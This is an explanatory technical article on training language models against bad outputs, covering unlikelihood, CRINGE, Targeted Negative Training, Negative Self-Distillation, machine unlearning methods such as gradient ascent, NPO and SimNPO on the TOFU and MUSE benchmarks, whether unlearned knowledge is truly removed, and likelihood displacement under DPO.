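Training on good answers at the same time doesn't fully protect these ordinary words. Suppose "of" is always the next word at a certain point in both the good and the bad answers, and training uses equal amounts of each. If the model gives "of" probability p, the good answers raise its logit by 1 − p and the bad ones lower it by αp. These balance when p = 1/(1 + α), so with α at 1 the probability settles at 0.5, even though no other word is ever correct there. Gradient ascent doesn't have this problem when α is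 below 1, because its downward push of α(1 − p) is always smaller than the upward one.

This balance is a better argument for a small weight than the supposed explosion. An α of 0.01 would leave such a word at a probability of 0.99. The smaller of the two main models in Mu and colleagues' tests wrote solutions of about 15,000 tokens, so if every token were of this kind, a solution would contain about 150 slips. The α of 0.0001 that Mu and colleagues chose would reduce this to one or two. This is only a rough guide, because real solutions are less uniform and decoding rules that discard unlikely tokens would catch many slips.

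Their results show that performance depends on the weight but does not fall steadily as the weight increases. On AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 35.4% with a weight of 0.0001, 26.7% with 0.0003 and 30.2% with 0.0005.

With the weight this low, the negative part contributed little, and nearly all the improvement came from the choice of correct solutions. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the same model scored 20.2% after ordinary fine-tuning, 26.2% after training on the improbable correct solutions alone, and 25.6% with unlikelihood added. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, the version with unlikelihood scored 29.0% and the version without it 28.4%, while the two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model tied.

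### The CRINGE loss

Unlikelihood training spreads the lost probability over the whole vocabulary. The CRINGE loss, which Adolphs, Gao and colleagues at Meta introduced in *The Cringe Loss* (2022), instead contrasts the bad token with a single other token. Jiang and colleagues had already contrasted bad tokens with the correct next word, but a collection of bad answers usually doesn't include the correct words. Adolphs and colleagues therefore take a substitute from the model's own predictions.

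For each token in a bad answer, the method takes the model's most likely next tokens, leaves out the bad one, and samples one of the rest according to their probabilities. It then applies cross-entropy loss as if the bad token and the sampled token were the only options and the sampled one were correct. This loss is log(1 + exp(z(bad) − z(sampled))), where z is a token's logit. Good answers receive ordinary supervised training, and a weight sets the strength of the loss on bad answers.

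One step lowers the bad token's logit and raises the drawn token's by the same amount, which is the bad token's probability divided by the sum of the two tokens' probabilities. If the bad token is "Sydney", with probability 0.70, and the drawn token is "Canberra", with probability 0.20, each logit moves by 0.78. This raises the probability of "Canberra" to 0.51 and lowers that of "Sydney" to 0.38. If the bad token is "Perth", with probability 0.01, and the drawn token is "Sydney", each logit moves by only 0.014, so this loss also pushes weakly against tokens that are already unlikely.

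The drawn token may be wrong. With three candidates, a penalty on "Melbourne" would promote "Sydney" about three times in four. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the model is good enough to suggest reasonable alternatives.

They also repeated the training on the model's own output. A classifier trained on the original good and bad examples labelled the model's new replies, and they added these to the training data for another round. The first experiment used BlenderBot, a chatbot with 400 million parameters, and tested whether it would reply to toxic messages without becoming toxic itself. The second tested whether its replies contradicted the conversation. The table gives the share of replies that a classifier rated acceptable.

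| Method | Safe replies | Replies without contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 59.4% | 79.3% |
| Choosing the best of several replies with a classifier | 74.6% | 87.0% |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 92.3% |
| DIRECTOR (a classifier built into the model) | 95.2% | 94.7% |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 95.3% |
| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9% | 96.5% |

On ordinary conversations, the CRINGE model's replies overlapped with human ones slightly more than the original chatbot's did, so by this measure the gains did not come from bland replies. The 99.9% is less impressive than it looks, because the same classifier labelled the training replies and scored the test. But CRINGE also beat the other methods when a separate toxicity detector scored the replies, so it is unlikely that the model had only learned the classifier's quirks.

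The third experiment most resembles the situation of a developer who has collected user complaints. It used about 22,000 conversations in which people had marked each chatbot reply as good or bad. Word overlap with human replies, scored from 0 to 100, rose from 14.9 for the original model to 17.5 with unlikelihood and 17.8 with CRINGE. Repeating the training did not raise it further. On topics absent from training, unlikelihood scored 18.5, one round of CRINGE 18.4 and repeated CRINGE 17.8. The bad examples were useful on this task, but the choice between the two losses made little difference.

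### Targeted Negative Training

Neither unlikelihood nor CRINGE specifies what the model's probabilities should be once the bad token is gone. *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi, 2024) specifies the original distribution with the bad token removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one. Of all distributions that give the bad token no probability, this is the closest to the original by the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old.

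In the running example, removing "Sydney" gives target probabilities of 0.67 for "Canberra", 0.30 for "Melbourne" and 0.03 for "Perth". Removing "Perth" raises "Sydney" only from 0.70 to 0.707 and "Canberra" from 0.20 to 0.202. Every remaining token gains in proportion to its probability, so the correct answer cannot lose probability to a more likely wrong one.

First, the original model generates outputs, and a person or program marks the bad tokens. A frozen copy of the model then provides its probabilities at every position. Training moves the model towards the rescaled distribution at marked positions. In most versions of the method, it also moves the model towards the original distribution at all other positions, which prevents the change from spreading to the rest of the text. Because the target is a whole distribution, nobody has to write a better answer.

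With the cross-entropy version of the loss, the first step at a marked position is identical to an unlikelihood step, since each logit moves by its target minus its current probability. Later steps differ because Targeted Negative Training keeps the target fixed. When "Melbourne" is penalized, the first step lowers the probability of "Canberra" to 0.195 under both methods. Further unlikelihood steps keep lowering it, by less each time, whereas further steps of Targeted Negative Training bring it back up to 0.22.

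Zhang and colleagues tested the method on T5, a Google model with 220 million parameters. One copy summarised news articles, and an automatic check found unsupported names or figures in 21% of its summaries. Another copy wrote replies to online comments, and a classifier marked 8.2% of them as toxic. One baseline penalised the marked tokens with gradient ascent and the other with unlikelihood, while both trained on the remaining tokens in the ordinary way.

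The table compares methods on the toxicity task at settings that removed at least 75% of toxic replies. BLEU measures word overlap with the original model's replies, and identical text scores 100. The last two columns count obvious faults in the generated replies.

| Method | Toxic replies | BLEU | Repeated words | Stray "??" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.2% | 100 | 16 | 4 |
| Gradient ascent and ordinary training | 1.8% | 13.6 | 287 | 136 |
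| Unlikelihood and ordinary training | 1.7% | 37.1 | 23 | 1,122 |
| Targeted Negative Training | 1.0% | 60.2 | 21 | 3 |

Gradient ascent changed the replies most and made the model repeat itself. Unlikelihood training avoided the repetition but put "??" into more than a thousand replies, presumably because some of the probability taken from unwanted tokens moved to it. Targeted Negative Training removed more toxicity than either method and changed the replies least.

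Its advantage was smaller on summaries. Only one version of the method removed 75% of the errors, and its summaries were slightly less similar to the originals than those from unlikelihood training (a BLEU of 49.2 against 50.3), though they had fewer stray marks. On PaLM 2, a newer model with one billion parameters, the method kept summaries closer to the originals only up to a 50% reduction in errors, and larger reductions were difficult to achieve. A target close to the original preserves the model's other behaviour, but it can also preserve some of the behaviour the developer wants to remove.

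It also needs labels on individual tokens. If a developer marks only one of several insults, the rescaling makes the others more likely. The developer can mark those later, since the order in which tokens are removed doesn't change the target.

Zhang and colleagues also report the most direct evidence so far on training against bad tokens alone. When they left out the ordinary training on the remaining tokens, the baselines produced only disfluent text after a few steps. They note that He and Glass, who applied gradient ascent to chatbots in 2019, also needed good examples to preserve performance. A push that fades as the bad token becomes rare is therefore not enough to preserve a model's performance.

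### Negative Self-Distillation

In September 2026, Pei and colleagues proposed Negative Self-Distillation, which requires neither collected bad answers nor correct ones. In ordinary self-distillation, a copy of the model is given the correct answer to a problem, and the model learns to imitate the copy's word choices. A copy that has the answer is unrealistically confident, and the model imitating it can learn to stop checking its own work. Negative Self-Distillation instead instructs the copy to reason badly and trains the model away from the copy's word choices.

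The model first solves a mathematics problem. Given the problem and its own solution, it then writes an instruction designed to cause a mistake, such as a description of a student who skips a particular check. Two frozen copies of the original model then compute a probability for every token in the solution. The reference copy receives only the problem, while the negative teacher also receives the bad instruction. The teacher only scores the solution the model wrote, so all the penalised text is on-policy.

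Each token's penalty depends on how much the bad instruction raises its probability. If the reference copy gives a token a probability of 0.20 and the negative teacher gives it 0.60, the weight, called the gate, is the difference, 0.40. If the instruction doesn't raise the probability, the gate is zero and the token gets no penalty. This is meant to avoid penalizing commas and common words, which are about as likely in good reasoning as in bad.

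Small fluctuations can slightly open the gate for tokens near certainty, so Pei and colleagues also changed the penalty. They pass the unlikelihood loss through a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The new penalty is the gate times 1/(2 − p). Its push on the token's logit is the gate times p(1 − p)/(2 − p)², which is greatest at a probability of two-thirds and fades as the probability approaches 0 or 1. At a probability of 0.99 and a gate of 1, the push is 0.01, compared with 0.99 for ordinary unlikelihood.

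The two measures work together. For example, if the model assigns a comma a probability of 0.99, with a gate of 0.01, and a doubtful "therefore" a probability of 0.50, with a gate of 0.40, the push is about 0.0001 on the comma and 0.044 on "therefore". Ordinary unlikelihood would push the comma twice as hard as "therefore".

In practice, the gate separates the two kinds of token less cleanly. Pei and colleagues sorted tokens into mathematical and mainly stylistic ones, and found that the average gate was still about three times as high for the stylistic tokens. The corresponding ratio for ordinary self-distillation was 5.4.

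The experiments used three of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, trained on mathematics problems without answers and tested on seven benchmarks. When the models answered without first reasoning at length, average accuracy rose by 2.3 percentage points for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, 7.5 for 4 billion and 6.0 for 8 billion. Ordinary self-distillation, which used the correct answers, raised it by 1.1, 1.0 and 0.3 points. The largest improvements were on hard competition problems. The 4-billion-parameter model, for example, rose from 23.8% to 35.8% on AIME 2024.

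Before this training, the same model scored 75.8% on AIME 2024 when allowed to reason at length. In that mode, Negative Self-Distillation added 3.0 points on average, and more than half of this came from a single benchmark. The training also roughly doubled how often the model wrote words such as "Wait" when answering without extended reasoning. Much of the gain in this shorter mode may therefore come from habits carried over from the reasoning mode.

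The model also probably doesn't learn from examples of bad reasoning in particular. When Pei and colleagues replaced the tailored instruction with a random Wikipedia passage, the 4-billion-parameter model improved almost as much. The method lowers the probability of tokens that become more likely when something misleading or distracting precedes the solution, without checking whether those tokens are mistakes. This signal differs from a user's report that an answer was wrong.

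The loss also includes a term based on the KL divergence from the reference copy. As implemented, this term slightly raises the probability of every token the model wrote, in proportion to the reference copy's probability for that token. Its weight is only 0.01, but without it the model moved away from the original in sharp swings, and training collapsed after about 120 steps.

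## Training on negative examples alone: machine unlearning

Machine unlearning is the one field where developers normally train a model only on outputs it should stop producing. A person may invoke a legal right to have personal data deleted, a publisher may object that a model recites its books, or a developer may want to remove knowledge that helps in making weapons. The ideal remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without this material, called the forget set, but doing so for every request costs too much. Researchers therefore look for a short round of fine-tuning that leaves the model as if it had never seen the forget set.

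This goal explains why the developer has no better answers to train on, only the ones the model should forget. Finding out what a model would say about a private individual it had never read about would require training such a model. Answering "I don't know" can reveal that the model was altered, because language models often invent answers about obscure people.

### The TOFU benchmark

Researchers compare most unlearning methods on TOFU, a benchmark that *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes as the de facto testbed for language models. In *TOFU* (2024), Maini, Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on all 4,000 pairs. The model's score on ROUGE, a 0-to-1 measure of word overlap, rose from 0.36 to 0.98.

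The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data) and remember the others, who form the retain set. Because the authors are fictitious, the model can only have learned about them from this fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a second model on the retain set alone also takes little compute, and this retrained model shows what perfect unlearning would look like.

One of TOFU's two scores, model utility, measures how well the model still answers questions about the retained authors, real authors and general facts. It is the harmonic mean of nine numbers, three for each group of questions, so a single number near zero brings the whole score close to zero.

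Forget quality measures how closely the unlearned model resembles the retrained one on the forgotten questions. For each question, the benchmark supplies a reworded correct answer, such as "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and five wrong answers in the same form, such as one that names romance. The truth ratio is the average probability of the wrong answers divided by the probability of the correct one, with each adjusted for length. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two models' truth ratios. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Researchers usually count a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

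This score is a p-value, so it depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the difference, and scores on different tasks are not comparable. The original model, which had forgotten nothing, scored 0.0005 on the 1% task and about 10⁻¹⁹ on the 10% task. The score measures resemblance to the retrained model, which is not quite the same as ignorance of the authors. Llama-2-7B scored only 0.003 on the 10% task before any training on the authors, presumably because it had not yet learned the style of the answers.

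### How gradient ascent collapses

Maini and colleagues tried gradient ascent on the forget set alone and two versions that added a loss on the retain set. A fourth method replaced gradient ascent with ordinary training on retained examples and on answers such as "I do not know" to the forgotten questions. Models began to produce gibberish on all four groups of questions after only two epochs, or roughly a dozen updates on the ten-author task. One model's answer about an author's career plans ended in "running running running", even though the model had trained with a KL penalty on the retain set.

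Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind Targeted Negative Training, tracked the collapse step by step in *Negative Preference Optimization*. On the 1% task, forget quality under gradient ascent peaked at the sixth update and then fell sharply. On the larger tasks it never reached 0.05. Forget quality falls along with utility because a model that writes gibberish doesn't resemble the retrained model. A developer could in principle stop at the peak, but its timing followed no clear pattern, and finding it requires the retrained model that unlearning is supposed to make unnecessary.

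The cause is the gradient derived earlier, which doesn't shrink once the model has forgotten an answer. The repeated words are also consistent with the squeezing effect, though neither study measured which outputs gained probability.

The usual fix is to add a retain loss, which is ordinary supervised training on examples from the retain set. Gradient ascent with a retain loss is called gradient difference. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared it with plain gradient ascent and two newer losses, NPO and SimNPO, on the 5% task. The last two columns give word overlap with correct answers.

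| Method | Forget quality | Model utility | Retained authors | General facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000000002 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.000000004 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| NPO and retain loss | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| SimNPO and retain loss | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

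The retain loss preserved almost all general knowledge but did not improve forget quality. It also protected knowledge of the retained authors poorly, even though the training included examples about them. Maini and colleagues also found that, with gradient difference, answers about retained authors worsened most, those about real authors less, and those about general facts hardly at all. Damage is greatest on material similar to the forget set, as expected from the shared weights described earlier.

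Gradient ascent seems to cause much of this damage. In *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024), gradient difference again lost a lot of utility on TOFU, and replacing only its gradient ascent term with another loss largely prevented this.

The table also shows that the utility score can hide damage. With NPO, overlap on the retained authors fell by half, but model utility fell only from 0.62 to 0.57. Some other numbers in the average rose, including the probability of correct answers about real authors and general facts, which partly offset the loss.

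### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues derived negative preference optimization (NPO) from DPO, whose loss depends on how far the chosen answer has gained on the rejected one since training began. In unlearning there is a rejected answer but no chosen one, so they deleted the chosen answer's term. The loss on each forgotten answer is then

−(2/β) log sigmoid(−β log(p/p_ref)).

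Here p is the probability that the model in training gives the whole answer, p_ref is the probability under the reference model, and β is a positive number that the developer sets. Since sigmoid(−x) is 1/(1 + exp(x)), the loss can also be written as

(2/β) log(1 + (p/p_ref)^β).

As p approaches zero, this loss approaches zero and can go no lower, unlike the gradient ascent loss.

To find the gradient, write r for log(p/p_ref). The loss is (2/β) log(1 + exp(βr)), and its derivative with respect to r is 2exp(βr)/(1 + exp(βr)). Replacing exp(βr) with (p/p_ref)^β, and multiplying top and bottom by p_ref^β, gives

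weight = 2p^β/(p^β + p_ref^β).

The reference model is frozen, so any change in r is a change in log p. An NPO update is therefore a gradient ascent update multiplied by this weight. When p equals p_ref, the weight is 2/(1 + 1) = 1 for any β. If p has fallen to a thousandth of p_ref and β is 1, the weight is 2 × 0.001/1.001, or about 0.002.

| Answer's probability relative to the start | Weight, β = 1 | Weight, β = 0.1 | Weight, β = 0.01 |
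|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One tenth | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| One thousandth | 0.002 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | almost 0 | 0.06 | 0.83 |

The bottom row is less extreme than it looks, because halving the probability of every token in a 50-token answer divides the probability of the whole answer by about 10¹⁵. With β at 1, the push on such an answer would disappear almost as soon as training began. With β at 0.1, a common value in DPO, the push fades over a more useful range. As β approaches zero, p^β and p_ref^β both approach 1, so the weight approaches 1 for every answer and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

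Unlikelihood training pushes weakly on any improbable token, whereas the strength of NPO's push depends on how far an answer's probability has fallen since training began. NPO shortens the period of squeezing but does not prevent it, because the first step is identical to a gradient ascent step even if the answer was improbable to begin with. In the earlier four-token example, a first step on "Perth" would raise the probability of "Sydney" from 0.70 to 0.80. On the second step, the weight on the gradient would drop to 0.35 with β at 1, but only to 0.92 with β at 0.1.

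Zhang and colleagues also proved that the weight slows a model's drift from its starting point, though only for binary logistic regression with forget examples that barely overlap. They measured drift by the change in the model's logits on those examples. The drift grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

The logarithm comes from the weight. Once an answer is unlikely, each further unit of drift divides its probability by about *e*, or 2.7. With β at 1, the steps shrink by about the same factor, so the next unit of drift takes about 2.7 times as many steps. Drift under NPO never stops completely, but it soon becomes so slow that exactly when training stops matters much less. The theorem doesn't cover language models, but the experiments show the same contrast.

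These experiments trained Llama-2-7B-chat for ten epochs. Only versions of NPO achieved a forget quality above 0.05 on the 5% task. On the 10% task, NPO with a retain loss was the only method to pass that threshold while keeping most of the model's utility. It was also the only one to pass when the forget set grew to 20% and 30% of the authors. It passed at 50% and 90% after the researchers raised the weight of the retain loss to 5 and 12, and utility stayed above 0.55.

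Two choices make these results look better than a developer could expect. The main comparison used the epoch at which each method reached its highest forget quality, which a developer could not identify without the retrained model. For forget sets above 10%, the researchers also measured forgetting only on the questions from the original 10% task.

The retain loss improved forgetting as well as utility. On the 10% task, forget quality rose as the weight of the retain loss increased from 0 to 2, but was lower again at a weight of 5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retained examples preserve the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives a fluent but wrong answer, much like the retrained model. Even in unlearning, the best results came from combining negative examples with ordinary training on good text, though that text answered different questions from the ones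 being forgotten.

### SimNPO and the trouble with a reference model

Fan and colleagues argue that the reference model is a poor basis for deciding how strongly to train against each answer. In their experiments, nearly all NPO weights were close to 1 during the first epoch, so NPO began much like gradient ascent and reduced utility more in the early epochs than their replacement for NPO did.

Models trained with NPO also forgot some answers better than others. On the 5% task, forget quality was 0.81 for the longer half of the answers, 0.58 for the shorter half, and almost zero for answers the model had strongly memorised. Fan and colleagues attribute the last result to the p_ref in the weight's denominator, which gives a strongly memorised answer a smaller weight. This explanation is incomplete, because it holds only when the answers being compared have the same current probability, and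 every answer has a weight of 1 at the start of training.

Their method, SimNPO, removes the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token. For an answer of n tokens, the loss is

−(2/β) log sigmoid(−(β/n) log p).

The full version has an optional margin, normally set to zero. If g is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, or p^(1/n), the weight on the gradient ascent update becomes (1/n) × 2g^β/(1 + g^β). With β at 1, the second factor is 0.95 when g is 0.9 and 0.18 when g is 0.1. The weight now depends on the answer's current probability, as in unlikelihood training, but applies to the answer as a whole. As β approaches zero, the weight approaches 1/n, which gives gradient ascent with less weight on long answers.

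On TOFU, forget quality rose from 0.79 with NPO to 0.99 with SimNPO, but the improvement is smaller than it appears because the test found no clear difference from the retrained model in either case. The gain on retained authors, from 0.47 to 0.54, is easier to interpret. SimNPO had a larger advantage on MUSE, a benchmark for removing news articles and books. In the books task, the original model scored 67.0 on questions about material it should keep. That score fell to 23.7 after NPO and 48.3 after SimNPO.

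Researchers still use SimNPO as a baseline. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes it as needing neither a reference model nor an explicit retain objective. That is true of the loss alone, but Fan and colleagues define the complete method as this loss plus a retain loss.

### How the methods rank

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these comparisons, gave eight methods 27 tuning trials each on TOFU. It scored forgetting, privacy and utility from 0 to 1 and combined the three with a harmonic mean. The privacy score is based on attacks that try to infer from a model's probabilities whether particular examples were in its training data. A model scores badly if it makes forgotten answers much less probable than a model that never saw them would.

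| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

RMU changes the model's internal representations of the forget data, and UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after adjusting the logits. The three remaining methods, which give the model replacement answers such as "I don't know", scored 0.14 or 0.15. Supplying replacement answers therefore gave no advantage in this ranking.

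NPO ranks low almost entirely because of its privacy score. It forgot more than SimNPO and kept nearly as much utility, but it went well past the retrained model's level of forgetting. Measuring privacy requires a retrained model, so Dorna and colleagues tuned each method only on forgetting and utility, which may have favoured settings that forget too much.

The ranking depends just as much on how the scores are averaged. A simple average of the same three scores would leave SimNPO first but move gradient difference from last place to second. Dorna and colleagues warn that different ranking schemes produce very different orders. The exact ranks therefore mean little, though SimNPO's lead over NPO is reasonable evidence of a better balance.

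*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that gradient ascent had a larger effect on the targeted data than NPO and described it as more capable of removing that data. NPO's gentler updates therefore prevent damage but also reduce forgetting somewhat.

All of these comparisons start from a known forget set, which a real request rarely includes. A songwriter may ask a company to stop its model from reproducing a song without knowing which documents in the training data contain or quote it. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) tested ways of finding this material for songs and books. Forget sets built by searching for matching words or exact passages often led to only weak suppression. The choice of data also affected what else the model lost, so a good loss function solves only part of the problem.

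### Removed or only suppressed

A model can stop reproducing a text but keep much of what it learned from it. Fan and colleagues measured both on the MUSE news task. NPO lowered the score for reproducing the articles word for word from 58.3 to 2.5, far below the retrained model's 20.8. It lowered the score for answering questions about the same articles only from 62.9 to 56.9, compared with 33.3 for the retrained model. With SimNPO, the question-answering score was 44.8. Both methods stopped the model from reciting the articles, but it could still answer many ordinary questions about them.

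These losses measure only output probabilities, so they cannot distinguish removing a fact from suppressing it. A model that stores a fact but never outputs it can have the same loss as one that never learned it.

One way to tell the two apart is to train the model further. If the knowledge is gone, an unlearned model should need as much training to learn it as a model that never had it. When Fan and colleagues trained unlearned models on part of the forget set, forget quality fell for both NPO and SimNPO, but more slowly for SimNPO. Some of this fall is expected, because any model learns from the examples it is trained on.

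Dorna and colleagues made the fairer comparison, testing roughly 400 models from eight unlearning methods against a retrained model. On their scale, 1 means that the unlearned models recovered no faster than the retrained model, and 0.5 means that they recovered twice as much from the same training. The score was 0.48 when recovery was measured by word overlap with the correct answers, 0.68 when measured by how easily the original text could be extracted, and 0.98 when measured by the probability of reworded correct answers. Many of the models had evidently kept something that helped them relearn, but how much depends on the measure.

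The knowledge can also come back without any examples of it. Dorna and colleagues describe earlier work in which reducing a model's numerical precision undid apparently successful unlearning, and other work in which rewording questions raised scores on supposedly forgotten material up to tenfold. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reversed the effect of unlearning by altering the model's internal activity as it ran, without changing its weights, and found that this recovery carried over between languages.

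*Erase or Hide?* (2025) proposes that some neurons, which it calls spurious unlearning neurons, learn to keep the target knowledge out of the model's output without erasing it. Later training can disturb this suppression, and the paper notes that this could happen by accident when customers fine-tune a model on unrelated data.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, separates methods intended to remove knowledge, which typically use gradient ascent, from those intended only to suppress it. It concludes that complete and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee with any method. The evidence supports this, but much of it comes from TOFU, where the model learned the facts during brief fine-tuning. Facts repeated many times in pretraining could be harder to remove.

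Whether suppression is enough depends on the purpose. It may be enough for a developer who only wants a chatbot to stop repeating a false claim, provided that later training doesn't bring the claim back. It is a poor way to meet a request to delete personal data, and a weak safeguard against dangerous knowledge in a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

For such models, one proposal is to start the negative training much earlier, during pretraining. *DETER* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods often fail after relatively little further fine-tuning, and tests the earlier approach on models of up to one billion parameters, trained from scratch with medical knowledge standing in for a dangerous subject. It was much harder to teach these models the subject through later fine-tuning than to teach it to models that had undergone ordinary unlearning or whose training data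 had left the subject out. The early training did only limited damage to the models' other abilities.

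## Preference training and how it differs

Outside unlearning, developers who train a model on a bad answer usually pair it with a better answer to the same prompt. The loss in direct preference optimization (DPO) depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, measured relative to a reference model, so it can fall while both answers become less likely.

### The DPO loss

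DPO grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a reward model to score answers. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is the sigmoid of the difference between the answers' scores. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a KL penalty of strength β.

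Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. They started from a known result about the language model that best balances score against penalty. It gives each answer the probability

p = p_ref × exp(score/β)/Z,

where p_ref is the reference model's probability and Z is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt sum to one. Solving for the score gives β log(p/p_ref) + β log Z. Both answers to a prompt share the same Z, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The language model's own probabilities can therefore stand in for the scores, and the loss on a pair is

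−log sigmoid(β(a − b)).

Here a is log(p/p_ref) for the chosen answer and b is the same quantity for the rejected one. Each measures how far an answer's log-probability has moved since training began. Lambert points out that DPO still learns a reward model, though people often misunderstand this because there is no separate one. The KL penalty has no separate term either, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as implicit in the use of the reference model.

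The derivative of −log sigmoid(x) is −sigmoid(−x). By the chain rule, a DPO update is a supervised fine-tuning update on the chosen answer plus a gradient ascent update on the rejected one, both multiplied by

β × sigmoid(β(b − a)).

This weight grows as the model ranks the pair more wrongly. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the sigmoid starts at 0.5. It rises to 0.88 if the rejected answer gains 20 units of log-probability on the chosen one, and falls to 0.12 if the chosen answer gains 20 on the rejected one.

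"Ranks" here refers to how much each answer's log-probability has changed since training began, because the weight depends on that change and not on which answer is now more likely. Suppose the chosen answer starts at a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one at −10. If training raises the chosen answer to −20 and leaves the rejected one unchanged, the sigmoid drops to 0.12, but the model still gives the rejected answer about 22,000 times the probability of the chosen one.

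The weight also shrinks slowly. The sigmoid falls to 0.01 only when the gap has grown by 46, at which point the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one has increased by a factor of about 10²⁰.

### Only the gap counts

Suppose the chosen answer to some prompt starts at a log-probability of −10 and the rejected one at −11. The table shows three ways training could widen the gap from 1 to 8.

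| | Start | Both fall | Chosen rises, rejected falls | Only chosen rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | −10 | −12 | −8 | −3 |
| Rejected answer | −11 | −20 | −16 | −11 |
| Gap | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| DPO loss, β = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Chosen answer's probability, relative to the start | 1 | 0.14 | 7.4 | 1,100 |

DPO assigns the same loss to all three outcomes. In the first, the chosen answer's probability falls to about 14% of its former value, but the rejected answer's falls to about 1/8,000 of its former value, so the ranking improves. Both answers lose probability, which goes to outputs that nobody compared with either of them.

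This freedom comes from the data as well as the formula. A comparison shows that one answer is better than another, but not how good either is. If annotators compared every possible answer to a prompt, the gaps between answers would determine their probabilities exactly, because the probabilities must sum to one. A typical dataset has only one pair of answers per prompt, so many different sets of probabilities fit it.

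Training on a negative example can succeed only by lowering that example's probability. A preference pair requires only that the rejected answer become less likely relative to the chosen one, so training could in principle succeed by raising the chosen answer's probability alone. In practice, each DPO update pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down, and it pushes the rejected answer down just as hard when that answer is acceptable but was ranked second.

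### Why similar answers cause displacement

Likelihood displacement is a fall in the probability of the chosen answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

They produced both kinds in a very simple setting. The prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model would say it, and the model replied with one token. After supervised fine-tuning on suitable replies, they ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt with a single pair of tokens. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over runs with different prompts. "Variants" are the same word with a leading space or different capitalization.

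| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" and variants, a variant of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |
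| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "Sure" |

When the chosen and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to other ways of writing the chosen token. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to the opposite answer, so training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could teach it to reply "Yes". Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to long answers, large datasets, limited model capacity or the preceding supervised fine-tuning. None of these is necessary, since displacement occurred with a single prompt and one-token answers, and Razin and colleagues found similar results without the initial fine-tuning.

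Their explanation concerns the model's last layer, which stores a vector for each token. A token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the features the model computes from the prompt. When training can also change these features, DPO on a one-token pair moves them in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. The subtraction cancels whatever the two vectors have in common.

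In an invented example, each vector has two numbers, one for disagreement and one for emphasis. Subtracting the "Never" vector from the "No" vector gives (0, −2), so the shared disagreement cancels and only the difference in emphasis remains. Each step adds this vector to the features.

| Token | Vector | Change in logit per step | Probability before | Probability after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
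| No | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Never | (2, 2) | −4 | 0.05 | almost 0 |
| Yes | (−2, −0.5) | +1 | 0.10 | 0.47 |

The gap between "No" and "Never" has grown by 8, as it should under DPO, but "Yes" has gained the most because its vector happens to point away from emphasis. A real update also changes the token vectors, which helps the chosen token. Whether the chosen token falls depends on which of the two changes is larger.

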